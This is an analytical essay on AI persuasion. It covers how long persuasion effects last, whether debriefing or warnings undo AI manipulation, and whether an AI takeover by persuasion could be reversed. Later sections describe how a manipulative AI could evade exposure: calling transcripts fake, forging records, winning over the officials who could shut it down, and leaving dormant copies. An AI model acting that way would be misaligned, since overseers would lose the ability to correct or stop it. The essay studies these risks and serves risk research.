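The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

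Almost a third of the people in the first three experiments did not answer the follow-up. Return rates were similar for the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for the missing participants. The researchers had registered plans for the experiments in advance but not for the follow-up, which left them freer to choose how to analyse it. The participants were also paid volunteers discussing policy with a stranger, so a follower's loyalty to a leader he has admired for years may fade at a very different rate.

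### Opinions, myths and conspiracy theories

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 AI models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults. It measured how much of the persuasive effect remained after one month, but only for conversations with GPT-4o. Among people who returned for the follow-up, 36% of the initial effect remained in a set of conversations on ten policy issues, and 42% remained in a set on a much wider range of issues.

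False beliefs about psychology seem to stay corrected for longer. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who believed at least one myth, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. One group talked with an AI that argued against the myth they believed most strongly, a second read a textbook passage about that myth, and a third talked with an AI about something else. The table shows how many points lower belief was in the first two groups than in the third, on a scale of 0 to 100.

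| | At once | After 10 days | After 2 months | Share retained at 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with AI | 36.6 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 55% |
| Textbook passage | 26.8 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 44% |

The gap between the AI group and the control group shrank mainly because belief fell in the control group. Among people who completed every survey, belief in the control group fell from 85 to 75 over the two months, although nobody had argued with them. Some fall was likely anyway, because Corbett and Tangen had picked each person's highest rating, and very high ratings tend to be lower the next time. Belief in the AI group rose only from 52 to 57, and most people who had given up a myth apparently did not take it up again. More people dropped out of the control group (20%) than the AI group (11%).

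Corbett and Tangen modelled their experiment on work by Thomas Costello and colleagues, who had an AI discuss conspiracy theories with more than two thousand believers. Belief fell by roughly 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In both experiments the AI was arguing for something true, so people who later looked it up would usually find support for what the AI had told them. They might not find that support if an AI had persuaded them of a lie.

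Two shorter experiments found no fading at all:

- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people. Those who had a reflective conversation with an AI became more willing than a control group to admit they might be wrong, and the difference between the groups was the same size 14 days later.

- In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people moved towards a chatbot's moral judgments, by 0.087 on the researchers' index at once and 0.158 after two weeks. But the index also rose after neutral conversations, so the difference between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

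Two weeks is too short to say much about power. The policy results are the most relevant because they concern politics and cover the longest period. Changes in policy opinions may also fade faster than corrections of myths, because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a policy.

### A model of monthly contact

Suppose that someone talks with the same AI once a month. Each conversation adds s points of support, and a share r of the effect so far survives until the next one. Then

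effect after this conversation = s + r × effect after the previous one

The effect stops growing when each conversation adds only as much as fades in a month. That happens at

s / (1 − r)

If s = 10 and r = 0.4, which are close to the experimental results, the effect is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off near 17. If the conversations then stop, the effect drops to about 7 points after one month and below 3 after two. On these assumptions, opponents who could end the contact would have little left to undo within a few months.

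More frequent contact raises the level at which the total effect settles. If 40% of an effect survives a month, about 81% survives a week, so the total effect of weekly conversations that each added 10 points would level off near 53 points. But only 8 or 9 of those points would remain two months after the last conversation.

But the ten-month follow-up doesn't fit this model. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points. Most of the effect must therefore fade early, while a small part lasts much longer. As a simple illustration, suppose 14% of each conversation's effect never fades and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% of the total after one month.

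| | 60% fades every month | 14% never fades |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months after a single conversation | 0.001 points | 1.4 points |
| Just after the twelfth monthly conversation | 17 points | 29 points |
| Two months after the twelfth | 3 points | 18 points |

After a single conversation, the lasting part of the effect hardly matters. After a year of conversations, it makes up most of the effect, so ending the contact removes less than half of what the AI has gained. The true figure probably lies between the two columns, since there is no evidence that any part of the effect is permanent. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different people, who talked with different AI models, so combining them gives only a rough estimate.

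Both columns are calculated as if the twelfth conversation adds as much as the first. Nobody has tested this, and it can't hold indefinitely, because the scale ends at 100. Later conversations could add less, because an AI may use its best arguments early and people who already agree have less room to move. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 points among those initially fairly favourable. But later conversations could also add more than the first if people come to trust the AI. Many participants had several conversations, but within each experiment these were about different issues, so they can't show how the effect changes with repeated conversations about the same issue.

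### What happens when contact is repeated

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that come closer to continuous contact. In the spring of 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one AI model about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their opinion. The paper describes the data but does not report whether these changes added up. Even a full analysis would leave doubts, because there was no comparison group without AI and the ratings record only how much people thought they had changed. The researchers also told the AI to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than win them over to a particular view.

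Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered were in the final data, mostly because the others did not complete all four conversations. Each session required ten exchanges and some writing. Many people evidently did not want to spend that much time arguing with a chatbot, even if it was only about once a week for a month.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants talked with an AI repeatedly over a month. Their agreement with it during conversations rose from 20.9% in the first week to 28.5% in the last, with no detectable rise after the second week. This looks like the levelling off in the model, though people may agree with an AI during a conversation and no longer believe it a month later. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people chatted for a month with a companion bot called Day. On average they became slightly more open to friendship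 with an AI, but two who had doubted the idea rejected it more strongly afterwards.

Experiments with news give better evidence on what happens when contact ends, although viewers can't have a conversation with a television as they can with an AI. For *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN for a month. Some of the viewers' beliefs and attitudes changed. Most of the viewers then went back to Fox News, and the changes largely disappeared.

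In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone did little, because few students looked for politically sensitive news. But when the researchers encouraged some of them to read foreign news for a while, many kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and the changes in their political views lasted. Unlike the Fox viewers, these students kept using their new source, so the lasting change is what we would expect if influence needs regular renewal.

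It can be hard to tell whether contact has ended. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some patients could consult a chatbot until their appointment was over. Three to six months later, the chatbot's effect on which diagnostic tests they had was still visible. One conversation may have changed what patients asked their doctors for. But they may also have kept consulting other AI tools, in which case similar advice kept renewing the effect.

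### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can also grow attached to a chatbot and fight to keep it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users found it warmer than the models that followed. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company soon gave paying users access again. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*, OpenAI said that only about 0.1% of users were still using it, which would still be 100,000 people on a service with 100 million users.

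The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion* reports that Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the week GPT-4o first disappeared. In about a third of them, users described it as more than a tool, and in 22% as a companion. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) had named the chatbot Rui and said that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Other users had more practical complaints, and some of those quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said only that the new model reasoned badly.

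The users mourned GPT-4o and also organised to defend it. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and some wrote to OpenAI's investors. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the campaign's posts by theme and found that about 11% were about collective action. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. GPT-4o gained defenders even though there is no sign that anybody designed it to recruit them.

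Users won a six-month reprieve for paying customers, and then OpenAI retired ChatGPT-4o. Some found ways around the decision. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss* describes Rae, a woman who had held an online wedding with her chatbot and moved it to a platform she had built herself. She said the new version felt different, like someone back from a long trip.

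The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, eight months after the model was withdrawn, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). That is a long time for an attachment to survive, but some people still had contact with the model because OpenAI offered versions of it to software developers. One prominent campaigner had held a live video session with GPT-4o that same week. He was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that people could run it themselves. If OpenAI agreed, it could never withdraw the model again.

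### Who can cut off the source

If influence needs regular renewal, how easily people can undo it depends on whether anyone can stop the contact. OpenAI could cut off contact with GPT-4o because the model ran on computers the company controlled, few people still used it, and a replacement was ready. Stopping a misaligned AI would be harder if copies were running on computers around the world, or if the officials responsible for the decision trusted its advice. A government would also hesitate to switch off an assistant that most voters used every day. If part of the effect fades very slowly, some of the AI's supporters would remain after it was gone.

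There are good reasons to doubt that an AI could keep up this kind of contact with a whole population. The first is that people have limited attention. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI without being paid. If 5% of a country did so every month, and the effect on each of them levelled off at 17 points, average support across the country would rise by less than one point. That could decide a close election, but it would not make most of the population loyal.

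This objection is weaker for an AI that people use for other reasons. Nobody had to pay Rae to talk to her chatbot, and hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots each week. An assistant or companion that brought up politics only occasionally could still do so many times a year with each user. But people who love a chatbot's company don't necessarily adopt the political views it expresses, and the GPT-4o campaign sought to keep the model, not to advance any cause it had promoted.

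Rival AIs could also cancel much of the effect. If two equally persuasive systems argued for opposite sides and people listened to both, the average effect would be close to zero. Human opponents would offset less of it. In the simple model, an AI that added 12.9 points a month against human persuaders who took away 7.3 would gain a net 5.6 points a month, and the total effect would level off near 9 points. Competition reduces the effect only if people hear both sides, and someone who relies on one trusted assistant may not. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the companies that build the best systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for. Several rival products might then all decline to make the same case.

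Finally, an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them. Social networks and messaging services can require users to prove who they are, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves. The checks would hinder an AI that had to approach strangers through fake accounts, but would do little against one that people had already chosen as their assistant. Only the company running that assistant, or a government with power over the company, could end the conversations.

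## Whether exposing AI manipulation undoes it

If nobody can cut off a persuader's contact with the public, his opponents may instead try to expose him by telling people that he manipulated them and how he did it. They hope people will then drop the beliefs he planted. If this worked, it would be much faster than waiting for his influence to fade.

Warning people about manipulation beforehand, or flagging it during a conversation, can limit how far their views move. Only debriefing, which means telling people afterwards, has to undo an existing effect, and experiments on debriefing have had very different results.

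### Telling people afterwards

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for the theory with some of them and against it with others. One experiment (1,092 people) used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and another (814 people) used the ordinary version.

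After the AI argued for a theory, the researchers told people it had misled them and checked that they understood. A second AI, which had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions, then rebutted the false claims one by one. The table shows changes in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Safeguards removed | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.7 | +11.9 |
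| Change produced by exposure and rebuttal | −17.7 | −14.6 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Other group, where the AI only argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third, probably because the researchers estimated them with different statistical models. In both experiments, though, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

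The manipulation may still have had some lasting effect. People who heard the lies and then the rebuttal ended up 6 to 10 points less sceptical of the theory than people who heard only the case against it. If the rebuttal had fully undone the manipulation, the two groups should have been about equally sceptical. The comparison is rough, because the second AI corrected particular claims instead of arguing against the whole theory, and people could end their conversation with it after one message. But the rebuttal may have worked largely by persuading people in the opposite direction, without removing all of the first AI's influence.

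Costello and colleagues measured belief straight after the correction, so their results don't show how long the effect lasted. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI debunking of theories about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, and found signs that the change in belief had partly persisted a month later. But people had come to believe these theories without an AI's help, and a belief that an AI has just planted may respond differently to correction.

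Debriefing achieved much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Of the people who used a chatbot instructed to promote these books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. Everyone then decided whether to keep their book or take $1, and decided again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

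At first, between 30% and 39% of the people in each group kept their book instead of taking a dollar. Among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, the debriefing lowered that share by about 5 points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. These figures include people who had chosen a book that nobody promoted. Suppose that 35% kept their book at first, that people who chose sponsored books were as likely as the others to keep them, and that only they changed their minds. Then about 21% of the whole group (0.612 × 35%) had kept a sponsored book, and the 5-point drop would mean that about a quarter of them gave it up. Even on that assumption, about three-quarters of the people whom the chatbot had steered and who had refused the dollar still wanted their book.

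### Why the results differ so much

One likely reason is that Costello and colleagues explained to participants why each claim was false, while Salvi and colleagues only told readers what had happened, without saying that their books were bad.

Nobody could have, because the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random. This suggests another reason. A reader who learns that the chatbot was biased has learned nothing bad about the novel and may reasonably still want it, whereas someone who learns that an AI invented the evidence for a conspiracy has lost a reason to believe in it. The two experiments also used different measures. A scale of 0 to 100 picks up small changes, but a reader whose enthusiasm drops a little may still prefer the book to a dollar.

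Costello and colleagues did not test disclosure without rebuttal, so their results can't separate these explanations. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments that come closer to that test. The 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and telling them about the bias afterwards did not reduce the effect. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, the lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, expressed surprise, since debriefing had often worked against misinformation. The result fits the idea that disclosure needs a rebuttal, but it also fits the other explanation, because people can have good reasons for an opinion on a social issue. The participants had also written some of the arguments themselves,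 which may have made the opinions feel like their own.

People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard had people try to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, then gave them scores that had been fixed in advance. Even after the experimenters admitted this, people given high scores rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. A likely explanation is that they had already thought of reasons for their scores, such as being a good judge of character, and the admission did not disprove those reasons. When the experimenters also explained how false impressions can persist, people's mistaken views of themselves mostly disappeared.

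Retracted information can also keep shaping people's judgment even when they remember the retraction. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed this in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) with a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Readers still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, but less often when the reports supplied another cause, such as arson. Exposing AI manipulation should therefore work better if it offers a true account to replace the false one.

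Support for a ruler usually combines beliefs that can be proved false with preferences that can't. A voter who backed a leader because of a scandal about a rival may desert the leader after learning that the scandal was invented. Another voter may have come to like the leader's policies after months of conversations with a biased AI. She can accept that the AI was biased and still like the policies, much as most of the readers kept their books.

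A careful manipulator could also avoid saying anything false. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information when it argued for a conspiracy theory. The instruction made it much less persuasive, but belief still rose by 4.8 points. The AI picked out suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them, so a fact-checker checking its claims one at a time would find little to correct.

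### Flagging manipulation as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for exposing manipulation during a conversation. In the experiment, 488 people asked an AI for advice on subjects such as work or privacy. The AI had secret instructions to push each person towards a harmful belief. About half of them used DISARM, a chat window that exposes manipulative messages. After the AI's third reply, these users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on the window tagged each manipulative reply. They could click on a tagged reply to see which phrase was manipulative, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

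Belief in the harmful statement rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, so the reduction was

(15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 ≈ 78%

People could be protected without arguing with the AI. About 40% of the messages from DISARM users showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives.

The 78% probably overstates what such a tool could do against a real manipulator. The AI wrote down which tactic it was about to use, and DISARM only had to display this in a window. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, their automatic detector agreed with human judges hardly more often than chance, and the human judges agreed only moderately with each other. The AI was also instructed to back off when someone resisted. A determined manipulator would hide its plan and respond to resistance by trying a different approach.

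A simple label had far less effect than DISARM. Salvi and colleagues warned one group of shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and marked those books "Sponsored". Of this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of shoppers who got no warning or labels, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that the label identified the promoted books but did not help shoppers recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. DISARM explained the arguments themselves, and its users also had more reason to resist because the AI was steering them towards something harmful.

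Most people won't notice manipulation by themselves. Only 22% of the shoppers whom the chatbot openly nudged reported any bias. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its nudging, 15% reported bias, and 41% still chose a sponsored book. Hiding made the chatbot about a third less persuasive, but it also left fewer people who might warn others. Exposure will usually have to come from someone who can inspect the system or compare many conversations.

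### Warning people in advance

Warnings about AI have often been less effective than older research suggested they would be. Smith and colleagues cite a review by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which found that preparing people for a persuasion attempt reduced its effect by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a longer version of the banner added that this could harm their relationships. Both versions lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the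 relationship.

The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. With the more detailed banner, people's belief that they were in the right was 0.09 standard deviations lower than without a banner, but the true difference could be anywhere from 0.20 lower to 0.02 higher. The banner had little effect even though it stayed on the screen as a reminder throughout the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood. The banners did not change that feeling, although they made people see the chatbot as less objective.

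In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people beforehand failed, as did telling them afterwards. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI gives some protection. What people are told may explain the difference, as it seems to with flags and debriefing. A person who knows only that a chatbot is biased still has to work out which of its sentences to distrust.

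### Distrust that spreads to the truth

Exposure can also make people trust honest sources less. Smith and colleagues measured people's trust in AI assistants in general before the experiment and again after revealing the manipulation to everyone. Trust fell whether or not people had used DISARM. For example, on a scale of 1 to 7, agreement that AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 4.8 to 4.3 among people who used DISARM and from 5.0 to 4.5 among those who didn't.

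Everyone had learned of the manipulation by then, so these figures can't show whether the manipulation or its exposure reduced trust. Costello and colleagues measured trust in AI after the manipulative conversation but before telling people about the manipulation. Trust had risen, slightly more than it had among people whom the AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory. The experiments differ in many ways, but together they suggest that people lose trust when they find out they were manipulated.

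Some of that distrust is healthy if AI systems do manipulate people. But an AI delivered the successful corrections in Costello's experiments, and corrections from a truthful AI could be less effective with people who have learned to distrust every AI.

Research on news has found a similar problem. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Katherine Clayton and colleagues compared a general warning about misleading stories with tags on particular headlines. Both reduced belief in false headlines, but only the general warning also reduced belief in true ones. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They found that all three reduced belief in true information as well as false.

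Even a small loss of trust in true stories can outweigh the benefit of a warning if most of what people read is true. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, 95 of them true, and a warning lowers belief in each false story by 10 points and in each true one by 2. Belief falls by a total of 50 points for the false stories (5 × 10) and 190 for the true ones (95 × 2), so the reader's beliefs become less accurate overall. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why exposing a specific manipulation is safer than warning people about manipulation in general.

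Distrust also helps people who want to deny the truth. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets from claiming that genuine evidence is fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. People read about real scandals involving politicians, and some also read a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The false denials raised support for the politicians more than apologising or staying silent did. They worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI-generated video was common, so video may offer less protection now.

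### If the manipulator can answer back

None of these AI experiments tested what happens when the manipulator responds to being exposed. In Costello's experiments, the first AI did not reply when the second rebutted its arguments. A manipulative AI that people still used could tell them that the transcript was fake, that a rival company was behind the accusation, or that it had made an honest mistake and had now corrected it. The research on politicians' denials suggests that some people would believe it.

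How many would have to believe it for the exposure to fail? Let q be the share of people who accept the exposure, and suppose that everyone else keeps the whole effect of the manipulation. Using Costello's figures for the AI without safeguards, the average change in belief from the start is then

13.7 − 17.7 × q

The net change in average belief is zero when q, the share of people who accept the exposure, is 13.7 / 17.7, or about 77%. If more than 23% reject it, average belief stays higher than it was before the manipulation. The manipulator may also need to keep the loyalty of only a few officials who could otherwise shut it down.

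The experiments also did not test a public with no trusted source of correction left. The participants learned of the manipulation from researchers who had no obvious reason to lie about their own experiment. In a divided country, many people would hear of it from a government or newspaper they already disliked. If people distrust the source, an exposure can backfire, as deprogramming sometimes did. An exposure would probably persuade more people if it came from several sources that normally disagree, such as rival parties or companies, but the experiments did not test that either.

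Whoever exposes the manipulation needs evidence. The second AI in Costello's experiments could answer every false claim because it had the full conversation and the first AI's instructions. A company that runs a popular assistant may have similar records, and a court or regulator could demand them. An AI running on computers outside its opponents' control might keep no records or forge them.

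## Whether takeover by persuasion counts as a recoverable catastrophe

A manipulated population may eventually take its power back, or it may never do so. This difference matters to writers on catastrophic risk because their main definitions depend on whether humanity can recover, not only on how many people die.

### Permanent loss without extinction

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), calls a disaster endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it, and terminal if it kills or irreversibly cripples its victims.

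A takeover can therefore be existential even if nobody dies. Bostrom's categories include permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never fully develops its technology, and flawed realisation, in which humanity fully develops its technology but in an irreparably bad way. A persuader who convinced everyone to give up further progress permanently would cause stagnation. One who kept technology advancing but used it for worthless ends would cause flawed realisation. By contrast, a war that killed 99% of people would not be existential if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

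In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Takeover by persuasion alone would most naturally lead to a dystopia, since both people and civilisation would survive it.

Permanence is a demanding standard. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a dictatorship that lasted a thousand years would take up a millionth of that time. Some forty generations would live under it, yet the catastrophe would count as recoverable if their descendants got free with their prospects intact. An opinion writer in the Khaleej Times objects to this kind of ranking. The writer argues that if enslaving most of humanity for several centuries made extinction significantly less likely,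 someone who always put existential risk first would have to choose slavery, which the writer refuses to accept. Bostrom's own rule, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, is less rigid, because he calls it a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral aims. Still, the objection is a good reason not to assume that a recoverable catastrophe is minor.

### Dystopias that people want

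The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, has an entry on dystopia that describes how Ord divides lasting dystopias according to who wants them:

- In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system but nobody can escape it alone. The entry borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Everybody hates this, but each person obeys for fear of the others.
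- In a desired dystopia, most people want the system. Bostrom imagines an advanced society that has handed everything over to machines and contains no conscious beings at all. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives were going well, but on many moral theories there would be nobody there for whom life could go well or badly.

A world whose people sincerely supported a misaligned AI would be a desired dystopia if it was also bad enough and permanent. If they only pretended to support it, the dystopia would be enforced or undesired, depending on whether anyone truly wanted it. The difference affects the chance of escape, because people who secretly hate a system may bring it down once they discover how many others agree, as the crowds in Leipzig did. A desired dystopia has much less hidden opposition to discover.

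The category can also change over time. The first generation might support the AI sincerely, while their grandchildren merely go along with it. *The precipice* points out that an idea's truth is only one contributor to "its ability to spread and to stick", though truth counts for more where people debate rigorously. A false belief could therefore last a long time and still eventually be doubted.

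Whether such a world is a dystopia depends partly on one's moral theory. Suppose an AI gave everyone the life of a comfortable person in a rich country today, but prevented anything better. Many people would call that a success, but a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a catastrophe because humanity could have achieved vastly more. We can't settle how bad a world taken over by persuasion would be just by asking its inhabitants whether they are content, particularly if the AI taught them what to want.

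### How AI might make a regime permanent

Human regimes have always ended eventually. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a permanent one could become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work.

Their argument starts with memory. A founder's wishes usually get lost because he dies and his successors reinterpret them. A computer could store a detailed record of those wishes, or even an AI that understood them, and compare later copies with the original. Suppose there are three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If the majority always corrects the odd one out, the record goes wrong only when at least two fail together, which has a probability of

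3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

More copies and more frequent checks can make the figure as small as anyone likes. AI systems would then carry out the wishes. They would not age, and their makers could test them for loyalty and use an earlier copy to restore any that drifted. Finally, the institution would need enough economic and military power to defeat rebels and rivals. With all of this, it could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years, unless something outside it, such as an alien civilisation, intervened.

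This claim assumes far more durability than past regimes have shown. If a regime has a constant breakdown rate, it needs a rate of about 0.00007% a year to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Revolutionary autocracies, the most durable regimes in the record, broke down at 1.3% a year, nearly 19,000 times that rate. Defenders of the argument can reply that past regimes fell because rulers died, armies mutinied and foreigners invaded, and that AI could remove these causes rather than just make them rarer.

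Copying protects goals against independent errors, but not against a mistake that every copy shares. If the AI misunderstood its founder from the start, checking later copies against the original would preserve the misunderstanding. The argument also depends on AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and a misaligned AI would face a similar problem when it built successors.

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, and he names lock-in as one of the series' weakest points. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later made the case much more fully. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the danger of a permanent dictatorship, does not dismiss such outcomes but still judges them not particularly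 likely, because a regime would face serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also set out to show what is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. They argue that an institution's goals could be made permanent, but they don't argue the same for its citizens' beliefs. An AI that ruled by persuasion alone would have to win over every new generation, and a single failure could end its rule. To make its rule permanent, it would probably need to stop depending on people's support.

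### Extremely costly or impossible

Research on what to do after a loss of control is only a few years old. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of the term and found no consensus that policymakers could use. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He bases his taxonomy on whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, the results last indefinitely, though they need not involve extinction.

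Among the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher separates adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines control, from accidental ones, such as gradual dependence on AI that leaves people unable to agree to switch it off. His distinction between costly and impossible can be applied to persuasion, force and sabotage, though he does not sort cases that way himself.

| Route | Regaining control is extremely costly if | It is impossible if |
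|---|---|---|
| Force | The AI's weapons still depend on power, networks and factories that people can shut down | The AI can defeat or kill everyone able to shut them down |
| Sabotage | People must make repairs while attacks continue | People have permanently lost the means to stop the attacks |
| Persuasion | Officials must act against an AI that much of the public supports | Nobody able to stop the AI will ever want to |

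Gruetzemacher would contain an AI by targeting the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to survive. In the mildest cases, this might mean switching off a single data centre. In the worst, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, probably disrupting food, water and medical care for billions of people. He thinks a decision that drastic requires very strong evidence of the threat and approval at the highest political level.

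A persuasive AI might be easy to stop physically but very hard to stop politically, because it needs to win over only the people who could order a shutdown. After a takeover by force or sabotage, officials may be desperate to stop the AI but lack the means.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which the AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. An AI that persuaded its supervisors to relax their oversight would fit both descriptions. Officials who mistook this manipulation for ordinary overreliance might restart the system too early. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" designed for a quick reset, but against a deliberate adversary he would keep each restriction in place until people had verified that the threat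 was gone.

A government that regained control from an AI could lose it again to the same arguments. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might use deception or persuasion to avoid being destroyed, or leave dormant copies on people's devices that revive when restrictions end.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at more crucial ones. A country that could not stop an AI from influencing its voters might still control its power stations and army, which would leave it in a bad but recoverable position.

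### Putting recovery into a priority

Bostrom rates a risk by how many people it affects, how badly, and how likely it is. To compare routes to takeover, we can separate the chance of a takeover from the chance that it lasts:

priority = probability of takeover by a route × probability of no recovery × value lost

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has a 2% chance of taking over by persuasion and a 1% chance of doing so by force. Suppose also that people fail to recover from half of the takeovers by persuasion and from 90% of those by force. If the value lost is the same in each case, we can compare the expected losses by multiplying each chance of takeover by the chance that people fail to recover from it, which gives 1% for persuasion and 0.9% for force.

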